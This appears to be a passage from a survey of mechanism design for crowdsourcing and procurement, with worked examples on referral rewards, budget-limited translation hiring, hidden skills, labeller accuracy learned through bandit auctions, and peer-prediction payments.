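In one example with ten workers, worker 9 is the best, with a cost of £1 and quality worth £8 four times in five and £10 otherwise, which gives an expected surplus of £7.40. The buyer reaches worker 9 through worker 2 and then worker 6.

| | Best surplus without them (w) | Payment if quality is £8 |
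|---|---|---|
| Worker 2 | £4.00 | £0 |
| Worker 6 | £4.00 | £0.50 |
| Worker 9 | £4.50 | £3.50 |

The buyer keeps £4. If the quality turns out to be £10, worker 9 receives £5.50 and the buyer still keeps £4. Worker 6 earns 50p because the buyer also reached worker 10 through worker 6, and worker 10 would be the best choice if worker 9 were absent. If worker 6 had kept worker 9 out, the buyer would have hired worker 10 and worker 6 would have earned nothing.

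Reporting honestly and inviting everyone is a dominant strategy. Each worker reports only on itself, so the buyer doesn't need to trust recruiters' opinions of the people they bring in. The worker who does the job is paid according to the result.

The mechanism doesn't always hire the best worker. Zhang and colleagues prove that no mechanism can always do so while also keeping everyone honest, ensuring that honest workers never have an expected loss, and protecting the buyer from loss. Suppose a job is worth £10, the buyer knows only worker 1, and worker 1 knows worker 2. Both workers always succeed, but the job costs worker 1 £4 and worker 2 £1.

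1. If worker 1 keeps worker 2 secret, an efficient buyer must hire worker 1 at any cost up to £10, and so must pay £10.
2. If worker 1's cost were only just above £1, secrecy would earn it almost £9, so the buyer would have to pay it that much for inviting worker 2. Worker 1 can claim to have such a cost, so it must receive almost £9 when its cost is £4 too.
3. Worker 2 should get the job at any cost below £4, so the buyer must pay it at least £4.

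The buyer would pay about £13 for a job worth £10. Zhang and colleagues' mechanism avoids this loss by giving the job to the first person in the chain who would be the best choice if the next person were absent. Worker 1 gets the job here and receives £10. The surplus is £6 instead of the £9 worker 2 would have produced, and the buyer keeps none of it.

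## Tasks that only workers with certain skills can do

In the earlier settings, any worker could attempt any job, with varying chances of success. But a translator who knows no Arabic cannot translate an Arabic page, so a buyer with pages in several languages first has to find out which languages each translator knows. Goel, Nikzad and Singla (2014), in *Allocating Tasks to Workers with Matching Constraints*, study this problem on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where buyers post many small paid tasks.

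The market can be modeled as a graph, with workers on one side, tasks on the other, and a line from each worker to every task that the worker can and will do. The buyer picks a matching, which is a set of lines with at most one per worker and one per task. The buyer knows the value of every task. Each worker has the same cost for any task, and only the worker knows that cost. The buyer wants to get the most valuable set of tasks done within a fixed budget.

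The budget rules out VCG, because the VCG formula doesn't limit total payments. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) introduced truthful mechanisms that never overspend. For some kinds of value, every such mechanism can do arbitrarily badly. But a buyer can secure a fixed share of the best possible value if buying more never increases the value that a further purchase adds.

### One rate for every worker

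In Goel and colleagues' TM-Uniform mechanism, the buyer pays everyone the same rate per unit of value. Suppose a buyer has £63 to spend on translating three web pages and values each page by its number of readers.

| | Cost | Arabic page (50,000 readers) | French page (40,000) | German page (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | £20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | £16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | £18 | No | No | Yes |

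For each page a worker can do, the buyer divides the worker's reported cost by the page's number of readers. Amal needs 50p per thousand readers for the French page and 40p for the Arabic one. Ben needs 80p for the German page and 40p for the French one, and Chloe needs 90p for the German page. The buyer tries these rates from the highest down. At each rate, the buyer goes through the workers in a fixed order, here alphabetical, and gives each the most valuable page still available that the worker can do at that rate.

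1. At 90p, Amal gets the Arabic page, Ben the French and Chloe the German. Paying 90p for each of 110 thousand readers would cost £99, so the buyer crosses out the line between Chloe and the German page.
2. At 80p, Amal and Ben keep their pages, which have 90,000 readers. That would cost £72, so the buyer crosses out the line between Ben and the German page.
3. At 50p, the matching is the same and costs £45, which the buyer can afford. The buyer then raises the rate until it uses up the budget, at 70p. The rate could not have gone above 80p, the last one that was too expensive.

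Amal receives £35 and Ben £28. Nobody translates the German page, although the three workers' costs total only £54 and a buyer who knew those costs could have had all three pages translated.

### Why workers report their true costs

Chloe could get work by claiming that it costs her £10. The buyer could then afford all three pages at about 57p per thousand readers, but Chloe would receive £11.45 for work that costs her £18. Amal would lose the Arabic page if she asked for more than £35, and asking for less would not raise her pay.

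But a single rate does not always make honesty the best choice for a worker. Suppose the budget is £60, the only pages are Arabic and French, and the buyer visits Dan before Eve. Dan can do only the Arabic page, at a cost of £34. Eve can do both, at a cost of £30. If both workers are honest, the buyer drops Eve from the French page, because paying 75p per thousand for the two pages' 90 thousand readers would cost £67.50. Dan then gets the Arabic page and Eve gets nothing. If Eve instead claims a cost of £26, she is still eligible for the French page when the buyer reaches Dan's rate of 68p. Both pages at that rate would cost £61.20, so the buyer drops Dan, and Eve gets the Arabic page for £34, which is £4 more than her true cost.

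Goel and colleagues therefore replace the single rate with a threshold payment, the highest cost that a worker could have reported and still got work. Eve's threshold payment is £27.20, so lying would lose her £2.80. For Amal and Ben in the first example, the threshold payments are again £35 and £28. The argument for honesty is now the same as in the second-price auction, because workers' reports affect only whether they get work. Workers don't mind which task they get, since all tasks cost them the same.

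### What the buyer gives up

TM-Uniform gives the buyer at least a third of the value they could get if they knew every worker's cost. Goel and colleagues assume a large market, in which no single worker can noticeably change the outcome.

Some of the loss comes from the single rate. Suppose a buyer has £100 and there are 100 equally valuable workers, of whom 50 have no costs and 50 have costs of £2 each. A buyer who knew each worker's costs could hire everyone for £100. At a single rate of £2 the buyer would owe £200, and at any lower rate only the 50 workers without costs would accept. Anari, Goel and Nikzad (2014), in *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*, study markets like this without skill constraints and show that a single rate always secures at least half the best value when each cost is tiny compared with the budget. They raise the guarantee to 63 per cent, the most any truthful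 mechanism can guarantee, by buying part of each worker's time and buying less from workers with higher costs per unit of value.

The rest of the loss comes from the matching. If the buyer visits Amal first and the only other worker is Dan, Amal takes the Arabic page and nobody is left for the French one, so the buyer reaches 50,000 readers instead of 90,000. A randomised version of TM-Uniform, which borrows from methods for allocating online advertisements, raises the guarantee from 33 to 39 per cent. *Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations* (2017) gives the same guarantee in large markets without randomising.

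Goel and colleagues tested TM-Uniform on a plan to translate the 5,000 most popular English Wikipedia pages into ten languages. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers which topics and languages interested them, how much they would charge and how many pages they would translate, then ran the mechanism on their answers. At small budgets French gained more readers than Arabic, because 66 per cent of the workers could translate into French and only 27 per cent into Arabic. Arabic caught up at larger budgets because it has more potential readers. The workers did not translate any pages, so the test shows how the mechanism spends money but not whether workers bid honestly or had the skills they named.

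### Hiding a skill and inventing one

In this model, only costs are private. The buyer takes the graph as given, and the proof of truthfulness doesn't cover workers who misreport the lines. In the Wikipedia test, however, the lines came from the workers' own answers.

Amal can gain by hiding that she knows Arabic. She then gets the French page, Ben gets the German one and Chloe gets nothing. The matching reaches only 60,000 readers, so the budget allows £1.05 per thousand readers, and Amal receives £42 instead of £35. The threshold payment is also £42. The buyer loses 30,000 readers.

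Hiding a skill helps Amal because she can change the rate on her own. In a market too large for any one worker to change the rate, it would not help under TM-Uniform. Each worker gets the most valuable remaining task they can do, and more valuable tasks pay more, so reporting fewer skills can only get a worker the same task or a lower-paying one.

This protection gives the buyer a worse matching. Suppose the buyer instead paid a fixed 70p per thousand readers and chose the matching with the most readers. Amal would get the French page and Dan the Arabic one, and Amal would earn £28. If she hid her French, the buyer would have two candidates for the Arabic page and none for the French. A buyer who preferred the cheaper candidate would choose Amal for the Arabic page, and she would earn £35.

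*Truthful Assignment without Money* (2010) shows that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than half the best value when only the participants know which places they can take and no money changes hands. For example, two participants can each take either of two places, and both prefer the one that is worth slightly more. Whoever gets the other place can claim to be suited only to the better one. A truthful rule cannot reward that claim, so it must leave the claimant with nothing, even though giving the claimant the better place and the other participant the remaining one would fill both. The rule then fills only one place, which yields at most slightly more than half the best value.

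VCG would remove the reason to hide a skill. Under VCG, a worker's profit is the surplus they add, which can't increase if they offer fewer skills. If a thousand readers are worth £1 to the buyer, Amal gets the French page and makes £20 when she reports her skills honestly. If she hides her French, she gets the Arabic page and makes only £14. But the buyer would have to pay Amal and Dan £40 each for work that costs them £54 together, and the £80 total exceeds a budget of £60.

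Falsely claiming a skill is easier to prevent. A worker who got the Arabic page at 70p by lying about knowing Arabic would collect £35 for a useless translation, because TM-Uniform's payments do not depend on the result. Payments that depend on the outcome, like those of Porter and colleagues, would deal with this, since a worker without the skill has no chance of success. Requiring a certificate or test would also work, because a translator without Arabic cannot pass an Arabic exam.

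Certificates don't stop workers from hiding skills, though, because a worker can choose not to show one. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models AI agents that can hide a capability but can't fake one. The idea goes back to Green and Laffont in 1986. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) explains that they found the condition under which a designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms where everyone reports honestly. Skills that workers can hide but not fake satisfy this condition, because a worker who can pass for someone with fewer skills can also pass for anyone that person could pass for. The buyer then only has to make sure that showing another skill never lowers a worker's profit.

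A test can make it easier for workers to hide their abilities, because they can fail on purpose. In *Dynamic Assessments, Matching and Allocation of Tasks*, Ahuja and van der Schaar (2016) show that when a planner assigns long-term work by test results alone, workers may underperform on some tasks to avoid getting them. In their mechanism, every worker tries every task once and then ranks the tasks. The planner then runs the Gale-Shapley procedure, in which workers apply for tasks in order of preference, and each task keeps its best applicant so far and rejects the others. Doing well on a disliked task doesn't hurt workers, because they apply for it only after being rejected from every task they prefer.

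The payments also reward effort. A worker who spends time e on a task produces output in proportion to e, is paid in proportion to the square of that output, and bears a cost in proportion to e². Profit is therefore a constant times e², so the worker does best with either full effort or none. Making full effort in the tests and then ranking honestly is a weakly dominant strategy.

Where no test is available, the wording of the question affects how honestly workers answer. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) paid students to play workers who were either beginners or experts. A beginner's report never changed their own pay, but two beginners who both claimed to be experts earned $4 each instead of $2, at the expense of a third player. Beginners reported honestly 20 per cent of the time when the choices had neutral labels such as "Option A", and 65 per cent of the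 time when they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". The effect might be weaker where a lie directly raises the liar's own pay, as Amal's does.

### When accuracy differs by subject

Many workers can attempt a task in any subject but do better in some subjects than others. *A Budget-Limited Mechanism for Category-Aware Crowdsourcing Systems* (Luo and Jennings, 2020) covers yes-or-no questions in categories such as cars and basketball. In its mechanism, INCARE, workers bid a price for each question they are willing to answer but don't report their accuracy. The buyer starts with a guess about each worker's accuracy in each category and revises it as the answers come in. Crowd labelling systems have developed this kind of learning much further.

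The buyer values an answer by how much it is likely to reduce uncertainty about the truth. Luo and Jennings measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely and zero when the buyer is sure. Starting from 0.69, an answer from a worker who is right 80 per cent of the time reduces entropy by 0.19, and one from a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time reduces it by 0.37.

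At each step the buyer takes the bid with the largest reduction per pound and accepts it if

price ≤ (budget ÷ 2) × (reduction from this answer ÷ total reduction so far, including this answer)

Suppose the budget is £40 and there is one question. The 90 per cent worker asks for £6 and the 80 per cent worker for £4. The buyer hires the 90 per cent worker first, with a price limit of £20. An answer from the 80 per cent worker would then reduce uncertainty by only another 0.07, about a sixth of the total reduction from both answers, so the limit falls to £3.30 and the buyer turns down the £4 bid.

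Winners receive threshold payments, which can be higher than their bids. Luo and Jennings prove that these payments still fit within the budget. They define each winner's share as that winner's fraction of the final total reduction, and show that no payment exceeds twice the winner's share of the halved budget. The shares add up to one, so the payments add up to at most the full budget.

The truthfulness result has two gaps. To find a threshold, the buyer reruns the selection without the winner, and the rerun may choose a worker whose answer the buyer never bought. Luo and Jennings do not explain what the buyer does then. They also define honesty one bid at a time, but a worker with several bids might gain by withdrawing one, because a smaller total raises the limits on the others. The second gap is common, since *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025) notes that the vast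 majority of work on budget-limited mechanisms gives each seller a single item with a single private cost.

Luo and Jennings tested INCARE on answers that 126 people had already given to 360 comparison questions about food, basketball, cars and countries. INCARE was up to 40 per cent more accurate than a method that also tracks workers' accuracy by category but pays everyone the average cost. Compared with two methods that ignore categories, it was at least 75 per cent more accurate at the smallest budget and at least 15 per cent more accurate at the largest.

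The set-up favoured INCARE somewhat, because the researchers made up the costs and assigned higher ones to more accurate workers. A method that pays the average cost would therefore lose its best workers. INCARE was still 58 per cent accurate when its starting information about the questions was entirely wrong, but guessing would have been about 50 per cent accurate.

### Honest profiles and honest answers

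INCARE assumes that workers give their real answers. *Eliciting Joint Truthful Answers and Profiles from Strategic Workers in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2022) aims to get both honest answers and honest profiles with one payment. A profile lists facts such as a worker's distance from the job and what their phone can do. The platform turns each profile into a score using weights that workers don't know. It then looks for the group with the lowest total score among those reliable enough for the task.

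A version of VCG sets each chosen worker's average payment. The platform then splits that average into a higher payment for one answer and a lower payment for the other, based on the other workers' answers, so that an honest answer pays more on average. Honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning it is a worker's best choice on average if the others are honest. This is weaker than an ex post equilibrium.

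Xiao and colleagues' guarantee that workers will report their profiles truthfully may not hold when a profile measures something other than cost. They treat cost as one kind of profile and compare payments without subtracting the cost of the work, but VCG makes honesty the best strategy only when that cost is subtracted. Suppose the platform needs one worker and two apply, with scores of 3 and 5. Under ordinary VCG, the worker who reports the lower score wins and is paid the other's reported score in pounds. The worker with a score of 5 could report 2, win, and receive £3. If the score measures travel costs, that worker loses £2. If it measures missing expertise, which costs the worker nothing, the worker gains £3. The answer payments offer some protection, because a worker without the expertise will match the others' answers less often.

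In a test of the mechanism, 30 volunteers answered 60 English grammar questions. Volunteers answered honestly about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about half under a VCG auction that did not reward honest answers. The majority answer was right on 55 of the 60 questions, compared with 32 under the auction. The app gave each volunteer a random number as a "profile", so the experiment did not test whether people are honest about their skills.

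### Recent budget-limited designs

Newer mechanisms allow for workers of unequal value, but usually assume that the buyer knows those values. *From Welfare to Utility* (2026) gives a mechanism for a buyer who wants the greatest surplus, rather than the greatest value, within a budget. The buyer ranks sellers by value per pound of cost and adds them one at a time while a single rate can still cover everyone. But if one seller alone offers more than about 41 per cent of the surplus that the others could produce within the budget, the buyer hires only that seller. Each hired seller is paid the highest cost they could have reported and still been hired, so reporting costs honestly is a dominant strategy.

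The check protects a buyer when one seller is worth far more than the rest, but in a small market it can lose much of the possible surplus. Take the £63 example again, with a thousand readers worth £1 and Amal able to do only the Arabic page, Ben only the French and Chloe only the German. Amal would produce a surplus of £30, and Ben and Chloe together £26. The buyer therefore hires Amal alone and pays her £26, for a surplus of £30 out of a possible £56.

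A fixed budget also makes it harder to pay for results. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who knows every worker's cost and chances of success but cannot see how hard anyone works. Suppose a worker has a cost of £20 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time with effort and never without it. The buyer must promise £25 for success, and must set aside £25 even though the average payment is £20.

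Hiring in sequence frees some of that money. With £50 and three such workers, a buyer who makes all the offers at once can afford only two workers and expects 1.6 successes. A buyer who waits for each result can also hire the third worker if either of the first two fails, which raises the expected number to about 1.9. Feldman and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence is computationally hard even when each worker has only two levels of effort and two possible results. For workers who cannot succeed without effort, they give a fast method that achieves at least a sixth of the best expected value.

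## Crowd labelling, where accuracy is learned from past answers

A buyer who needs thousands of photographs sorted, or a second opinion on one hard decision, can ask several people the same yes-or-no question and combine their answers. A labeller's accuracy is the chance that their answer is right. It plays the same role as the chance of success in earlier sections, but the buyer cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one when it arrives, and the value of each answer depends on who else has answered.

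### Labellers who know their own accuracy

In *A Quality Assuring Mechanism for Crowdsourcing with Strategic Experts*, Bhat, Nath and colleagues give the example of a hospital that sends a patient's records to outside doctors before a risky operation. The hospital knows what each doctor's time costs, but only the doctors know how often they are right. Later, everyone sees whether the patient recovers.

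*A Mechanism to Optimally Balance Cost and Quality of Labeling Tasks* (Bhat, Nath and colleagues, 2014), a revised version of the work, sets out the mechanism, called QUEST.

1. Each labeller reports an accuracy.
2. The buyer hires the group with the highest expected surplus, which is the expected value of the best decision the buyer could make with the group's answers, minus the group's costs.
3. The buyer weighs the answers by the reported accuracies and makes the decision.
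4. Once the true answer is known, the buyer pays each hired labeller

payment to labeller i = i's cost + α × (realised surplus − expected surplus without i)

Here α is a fixed share between 0 and 1. Suppose a right decision is worth £100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and yes and no are equally likely. Ravi is right 90 per cent of the time and has a cost of £10. Sue is right 80 per cent of the time and has a cost of £5. The expected surplus is £80 with Ravi alone and £75 with Sue alone. It is also £75 with both, because the buyer would follow Ravi whenever they disagreed. So the buyer hires only Ravi. If α is 0.2, Ravi receives £13 if he is right and pays £7 if he is wrong, so his average profit after his cost is £1.

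If Sue claims 95 per cent, she gets the job instead. She then receives £8 when right and pays £12 when wrong, an average of £4 for work that costs her £5.

Porter and colleagues proposed a similar payment for a buyer who can check costs. In labelling, though, a false report can both put the wrong people in the group and make the buyer follow the wrong member when the group disagrees. A labeller who exaggerates bears a share of the loss from both errors. Honesty is only an ex post equilibrium, because the weights are right only if the other labellers also report honestly.

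The share must be small enough that the buyer doesn't expect to lose money. If the buyer could at least break even on average by deciding without advice, a share of 1/n is safe, where n is the number of labellers available. Otherwise the limit is lower. Suppose there are five labellers, the best decision without advice loses £40 on average, and the surplus would be £10 even if all the labellers had the lowest accuracies the buyer thinks possible. The share can then be at most 10/(5 × (10 + 40)), or 4 per cent. If the surplus with advice is negative, somebody must lose by taking part, whatever the payments.

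A small share gives labellers little reason to work hard, because working badly saves them money. If Ravi guesses at random, the buyer loses £40 on average and Ravi's share of the loss is £8, but he saves £10 by not looking. His share would have to be above 25 per cent to make him look. Bhat and colleagues overlook this saving when they argue that a labeller cannot gain by working badly once hired, because the result would be the same as exaggerating and then working normally. The mechanism also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, which Bhat and colleagues call "often a dangerous assumption".

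Both versions leave private costs to future work, and the 2014 paper describes the problem with several kinds of private information as "fundamentally harder". If the buyer had to rely on Ravi to report his own cost, Ravi could claim £14, still get the job, and raise his average profit from £1 to £4.20. A share of 100 per cent would solve this, because the reported cost would then cancel out of the payment and leave the SingleTask rule. But a buyer who hired several labellers on those terms could pay them more than the whole surplus.

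### When nobody knows who is accurate

New labellers may not know how accurate they are. The buyer can find out by giving them work and checking the results, but spends money on every question that goes to a poor labeller. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with different, unknown odds. Each pull gives information about only one machine, so the gambler has to divide the pulls between trying machines out and playing the one that has done best so far.

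Regret measures how well the gambler does. For a buyer, it is the total surplus lost by not knowing everyone's accuracy from the start. If the best labeller produces a surplus of £6 per question and the buyer gives 30 questions to someone who produces £2 per question, the regret is £120.

A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), favours workers with few past results. The buyer adds a margin to each worker's average result, subtracts the worker's price, and picks the worker with the highest total. The margin halves each time the number of observations of that worker quadruples, so the buyer soon stops picking a poor worker. Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, show that if everyone bids honestly, regret under this method grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Over a million tasks, regret is on the order of a thousand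 times the most a single task can be worth.

### How a bid changes what the buyer learns

Learning accuracy from past answers can weaken the incentive to bid honestly. Suppose a buyer has ten questions and values each right answer at £10. The buyer knows from experience that Nina is right 80 per cent of the time. Omar is new, so the buyer assumes that he is also right 80 per cent of the time until his first mistake, and 60 per cent after it. He is actually right half the time. Nina's cost is £2 a question, and Omar honestly bids £3. For each question, the buyer hires whoever offers the higher estimated surplus and makes a threshold payment, as in the translation example.

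If Nina bids £2, her estimated surplus is £6 and Omar's is £5, so she gets all ten questions. She receives £3 for each, because Omar would have won if she had bid more than that. Her profit is £10.

If Nina bids £3.50, her estimated surplus drops to £4.50 and Omar gets the first question. He keeps getting questions until he makes a mistake, which takes about two questions on average. His estimated surplus then falls to £3. Nina gets the remaining eight questions and now earns £5 for each, because she could ask that much and still beat him. Her profit is £24.

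Each of these auctions would be truthful on its own. But Nina gains by losing early on, because the buyer then learns how bad her rival Omar is and pays more for her work. The two questions that go to Omar reduce the total surplus by £8.

### Keeping bids out of the learning

The simplest remedy is to learn workers' accuracy before holding the auction. In the explore-then-commit mechanism that Chen and colleagues describe, the buyer first gives every worker a fixed number of tasks, ignoring their bids, and pays them the highest cost any worker could have. The buyer then fixes the accuracy estimates and uses them in an auction like the one above for all later tasks. Bids can't affect the estimates, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy.

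Keeping bids out of the learning phase slows learning. With M trial tasks out of T, regret from the trials is at most about M. The estimates are off by about 1/√M, which can add regret on every later task, up to T/√M in total. The two sources of regret balance when M is about T to the power 2/3. For a million tasks, that means 10,000 trials and regret on the order of 10,000, ten times as much as UCB with honest bidders. This is close to the lowest possible for a truthful bandit mechanism without randomness. *An Incentive Compatible Multi-Armed-Bandit Crowdsourcing Mechanism with Quality Assurance* (Jain, Gujar and colleagues, 2015) cites proofs from 2009, by two separate teams, that such a mechanism must keep bids out of its learning phase, and that its worst-case regret therefore grows at least as fast as T to the power 2/3.

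Chen and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the buyer, after a shorter trial period, freezes only the estimates that set prices and goes on learning whom to hire. Nina could no longer raise her price by letting Omar fail. She could still influence who gets work, and errors in the frozen prices would persist, so honesty is only approximately the best choice. With a million tasks and 1,000 trials, regret is again on the order of 1,000, and the average gain from a false bid is on the order of 3 per cent of the highest possible cost per task. This guarantee holds only if the best worker is clearly better than the next. A lower bound shows that any mechanism that freezes its prices in this way and has regret this low must allow a gain from false bids about this large.

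The researchers simulated three suppliers and three kinds of task. To test the compromise, they searched for profitable false bids and let the suppliers know more than the buyer. The table gives the regret.

| Number of tasks | Frozen prices, honest bids | Frozen prices, strategic bids | Explore then commit, honest bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
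| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

With 50,000 tasks, strategic bidding eliminated the advantage of the compromise, although the figure of 805 varied widely between runs. With 200,000 or more tasks, strategic bidding made little difference.

Bids can influence quality estimates in ways that are easy to miss. Chen and colleagues examined another 2026 auction, designed for choosing among providers of language models. Its proof of truthfulness treats the quality estimates as independent of the bids, but the bids help decide which providers stay in the pool for trials. Chen and colleagues conclude that the proof does not yet establish exact truthfulness.

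### Finding the right payment

The alternative is to let bids affect who gets tried and to change what the buyer pays. This works only if the allocation rule is monotone, meaning that asking a lower price never reduces the work a worker gets. Suppose instead that a worker got 40 tasks by bidding £2 per task and 60 by bidding £3. If each task cost the worker £2, they would bid honestly only if the higher bid brought in at most £40 more, the cost of 20 extra tasks. If each task cost £3, they would bid honestly only if it brought in at least £60 more, and no payments can satisfy both conditions.

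When the rule is monotone, there is a payment that makes honesty best:

payment = bid × tasks received + the sum, over every higher price, of the tasks the worker would have received at that price

Nina would receive ten questions at any bid below £3, about eight at a bid between £3 and £5, and none above £5. If she bids her true cost of £2 per question, she should receive 10 × £2, plus 10 × £1 for the prices from £2 to £3, plus 8 × £2 for the prices from £3 to £5. The total is £46, which gives her a profit of £26. Bidding £3.50 would bring her £40 for eight questions and a profit of £24, so she no longer gains by overstating her cost.

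However, the buyer cannot work out the £46. If Nina bids £2, Omar never answers a question, so the buyer never learns how many questions Nina would have been given had she bid £4.

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins found a way round this in 2010, and *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* (Bhat, Jain and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for a buyer. For example, the maximum cost might be £10 and the chance of changing any bid one in ten.

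1. Nine times in ten, the buyer leaves Nina's bid at £2, runs the allocation and pays her £2 a question.
2. One time in ten, the buyer replaces her bid with a random figure between £2 and £10 and runs the allocation with that figure instead.
3. In that case she still receives £2 for each question she gets, plus a bonus of (£10 − £2) ÷ 0.1 = £80 a question.

The replacement figure is between £2 and £3 one time in eight, which gives Nina ten questions, and between £3 and £5 two times in eight, which gives her about eight. Her average bonus is 0.1 × (10/8 + 16/8) × £80 = £26, which equals the profit she should have. The buyer doesn't need to know what would have happened at other prices, because it occasionally tries one of them. After changing a bid, the buyer may raise it again with the same one in ten chance, so that Nina faces the same conditions as someone who had bid the new figure. The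 calculation above leaves out these repeated raises.

An honest worker never loses money under this scheme, but her profit depends on chance. Nina makes nothing about 96 times in 100, and £640 or more the rest of the time. A worker who dislikes risk might prefer to bid £2.90 and be nearly certain of a small profit. Changing bids less often does less harm to the allocation but makes the bonuses larger. If the chance of changing a bid were one in a hundred, the bonus would be £800 a question.

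### Meeting an accuracy target

Jain and colleagues use this lottery for a buyer who wants several labellers on each question. The buyer sets a target, such as a combined answer that is wrong less than 10 per cent of the time, and looks for the cheapest group that meets it. Only the labellers know their own costs, nobody knows how accurate they are, and the buyer sees the true answer after each question. Their example is a firm that gives clients trading tips for the day and knows by the evening which were right.

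The buyer keeps a range for each labeller's accuracy. After N answers the range is the labeller's score so far, plus or minus

√( ln(2n/μ) / 2N )

where n is the number of labellers and μ is the chance the buyer will accept that some range is wrong. With ten labellers and μ at 1 per cent, a labeller with 340 right answers out of 400 has a range of about 75 to 95 per cent.

For each question, the buyer finds the cheapest group that would meet the target if every labeller were at the top of their accuracy range. The buyer then checks whether this group would still meet the target if every labeller were at the bottom of their range. If it would, the buyer stops searching and uses the group for all the remaining questions. The group is good enough because it meets the target even under the pessimistic assumption. No cheaper group is good enough, because such a group would also have met the target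 under the optimistic assumption and been chosen instead.

If the group fails the pessimistic test, the buyer needs extra labellers for that question. When costs are public, the buyer can add just enough to be safe. But this top-up ignores price, so a labeller might get more work by bidding higher. When costs are private, Jain and colleagues therefore have the buyer hire everybody until the search is over, which gives all the labellers the same record whatever anyone bids. A lower bid can keep a labeller in the final group, or prolong the search while everyone has work, but it never reduces the number of questions the labeller gets, so the rule is monotone. The lottery turns this rule into a truthful mechanism. Honest bids are best whatever the others bid and whichever questions each labeller gets right. The guarantee covers only bids, since the model takes each labeller's accuracy as fixed.

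The length of the search depends on how close any group comes to the target. Let d be an error in the accuracies too small to move any group from one side of the target to the other. With probability 1 − μ, the search takes at most

(2/d²) × ln(2n/μ)

questions. For the same ten labellers, that is about 6,100 questions if d is five percentage points, and about 152,000 if d is one point, with all ten working on every question. The number of questions to come hardly matters, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/μ. If some group lies almost exactly on the target, the search may never end. Jain and colleagues suggest searching for the cheapest group that is right 95 per cent of the time and accepting it once the buyer is sure of 90.

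Hiring everybody is expensive in a large crowd. In simulations with 1,100 labellers, 600 had a cost of 20 and an accuracy of two thirds, while the other 500 had costs between 10 and 20 and accuracies between two thirds and 100%. Employing all of them costs about 19,500 a question, but about 20 well-chosen labellers costing around 210 in total would have been enough. A refined version drops labellers early if, even at the highest accuracy in their estimated range, they would be worse value than a group that already suffices. It is still monotone, because a lower bid can only delay a labeller's removal. In the simulations, this version cut costs sharply within a few questions.

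None of the methods missed the accuracy target in 1,200 runs, but the target was easy to meet because the simulations used a very cautious formula to estimate each group's accuracy. For a target of 90 per cent, the formula requires 18 labellers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, although a majority vote of three of them would be right 97 per cent of the time. A buyer who used an exact calculation would need far fewer labellers.

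### Suppliers who can hide their capacity

A labeller may also have a private limit on how much work they can take on. Bhat and colleagues study this using the example of a hospital that buys a generic drug from several manufacturers. Each manufacturer privately knows its cost per unit and its capacity. It can understate its capacity, but it would be caught if it promised more than it could deliver. The buyer wants to maximise its own profit rather than total surplus.

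2D-OPT, an auction for known qualities, scores each supplier by the value of a unit minus its cost and an allowance. The allowance is the chance that a supplier's cost is below the reported cost, divided by the probability density at that cost. It is subtracted because a buyer who accepts a higher cost must also pay more to every supplier whose cost might have been lower. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £10, the allowance equals the cost, so the score is the value minus twice the cost.

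| | Value of a unit | Cost | Capacity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | £18 | £4 | 60 | £10 |
| Supplier B | £16 | £5 | 60 | £6 |
| Supplier C | £14 | £6 | 60 | £2 |

A buyer who needs 100 units takes 60 from A and 40 from B. Suppliers receive a threshold payment for each unit. Without A, the buyer would get 20 more units from B and 40 from C. A would lose the 20 units to B at a cost above £6 and the 40 units to C at a cost above £8, so A receives 20 × £6 + 40 × £8 = £440, a profit of £200.

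If A claims a capacity of only 30, the buyer uses up all of B's capacity, and C is A's only rival. A receives £8 for every unit, but sells only 30 and makes a profit of £120. Amal raised the rate on all her work by hiding her Arabic, but A already receives the higher price on the units that only C could replace, so it gains nothing by creating a shortage.

Reporting both cost and capacity truthfully is a dominant strategy for suppliers, provided the allowance doesn't make a supplier's score fall as its capacity rises. The buyer gives up some surplus to get lower prices. For example, it would turn away a supplier whose units are worth £11 and cost £6, because that supplier's score is negative.

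When the qualities are unknown, the buyer can use the learning version, 2D-UCB. The buyer purchases one unit at a time, scores each supplier by the top of its estimated quality range, and pays through the lottery. No change in one supplier's bid can switch a unit from one rival to another, so the bid affects when rivals are tried but not their order. This keeps the rule monotone without requiring the buyer to hire every supplier. The guarantee is weaker than 2D-OPT's, because honesty is best only on average over the likely types of the other suppliers and the likely run of good and bad units. In simulations, the buyer's average gain approached what it would have earned had it known the qualities from the start.

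### Answers that nobody checks

The labelling mechanisms described so far work only if the buyer eventually learns the true answer. A website that pays people to flag offensive images may never learn it, because checking every image would mean doing the work again. The website can still compare the labellers with one another.

Paying for agreement alone is risky, because everyone can agree by always answering "fine" without looking. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, subtract the agreement that would occur by chance:

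reward = agreement on a shared image − agreement expected from the two labellers' habits

The first term is 1 if the two labellers give the same answer and 0 if they don't. The buyer estimates the second term from other images, which the two did not share. It equals fg + (1 − f)(1 − g), where one labeller says "offensive" a fraction f of the time and the other a fraction g.

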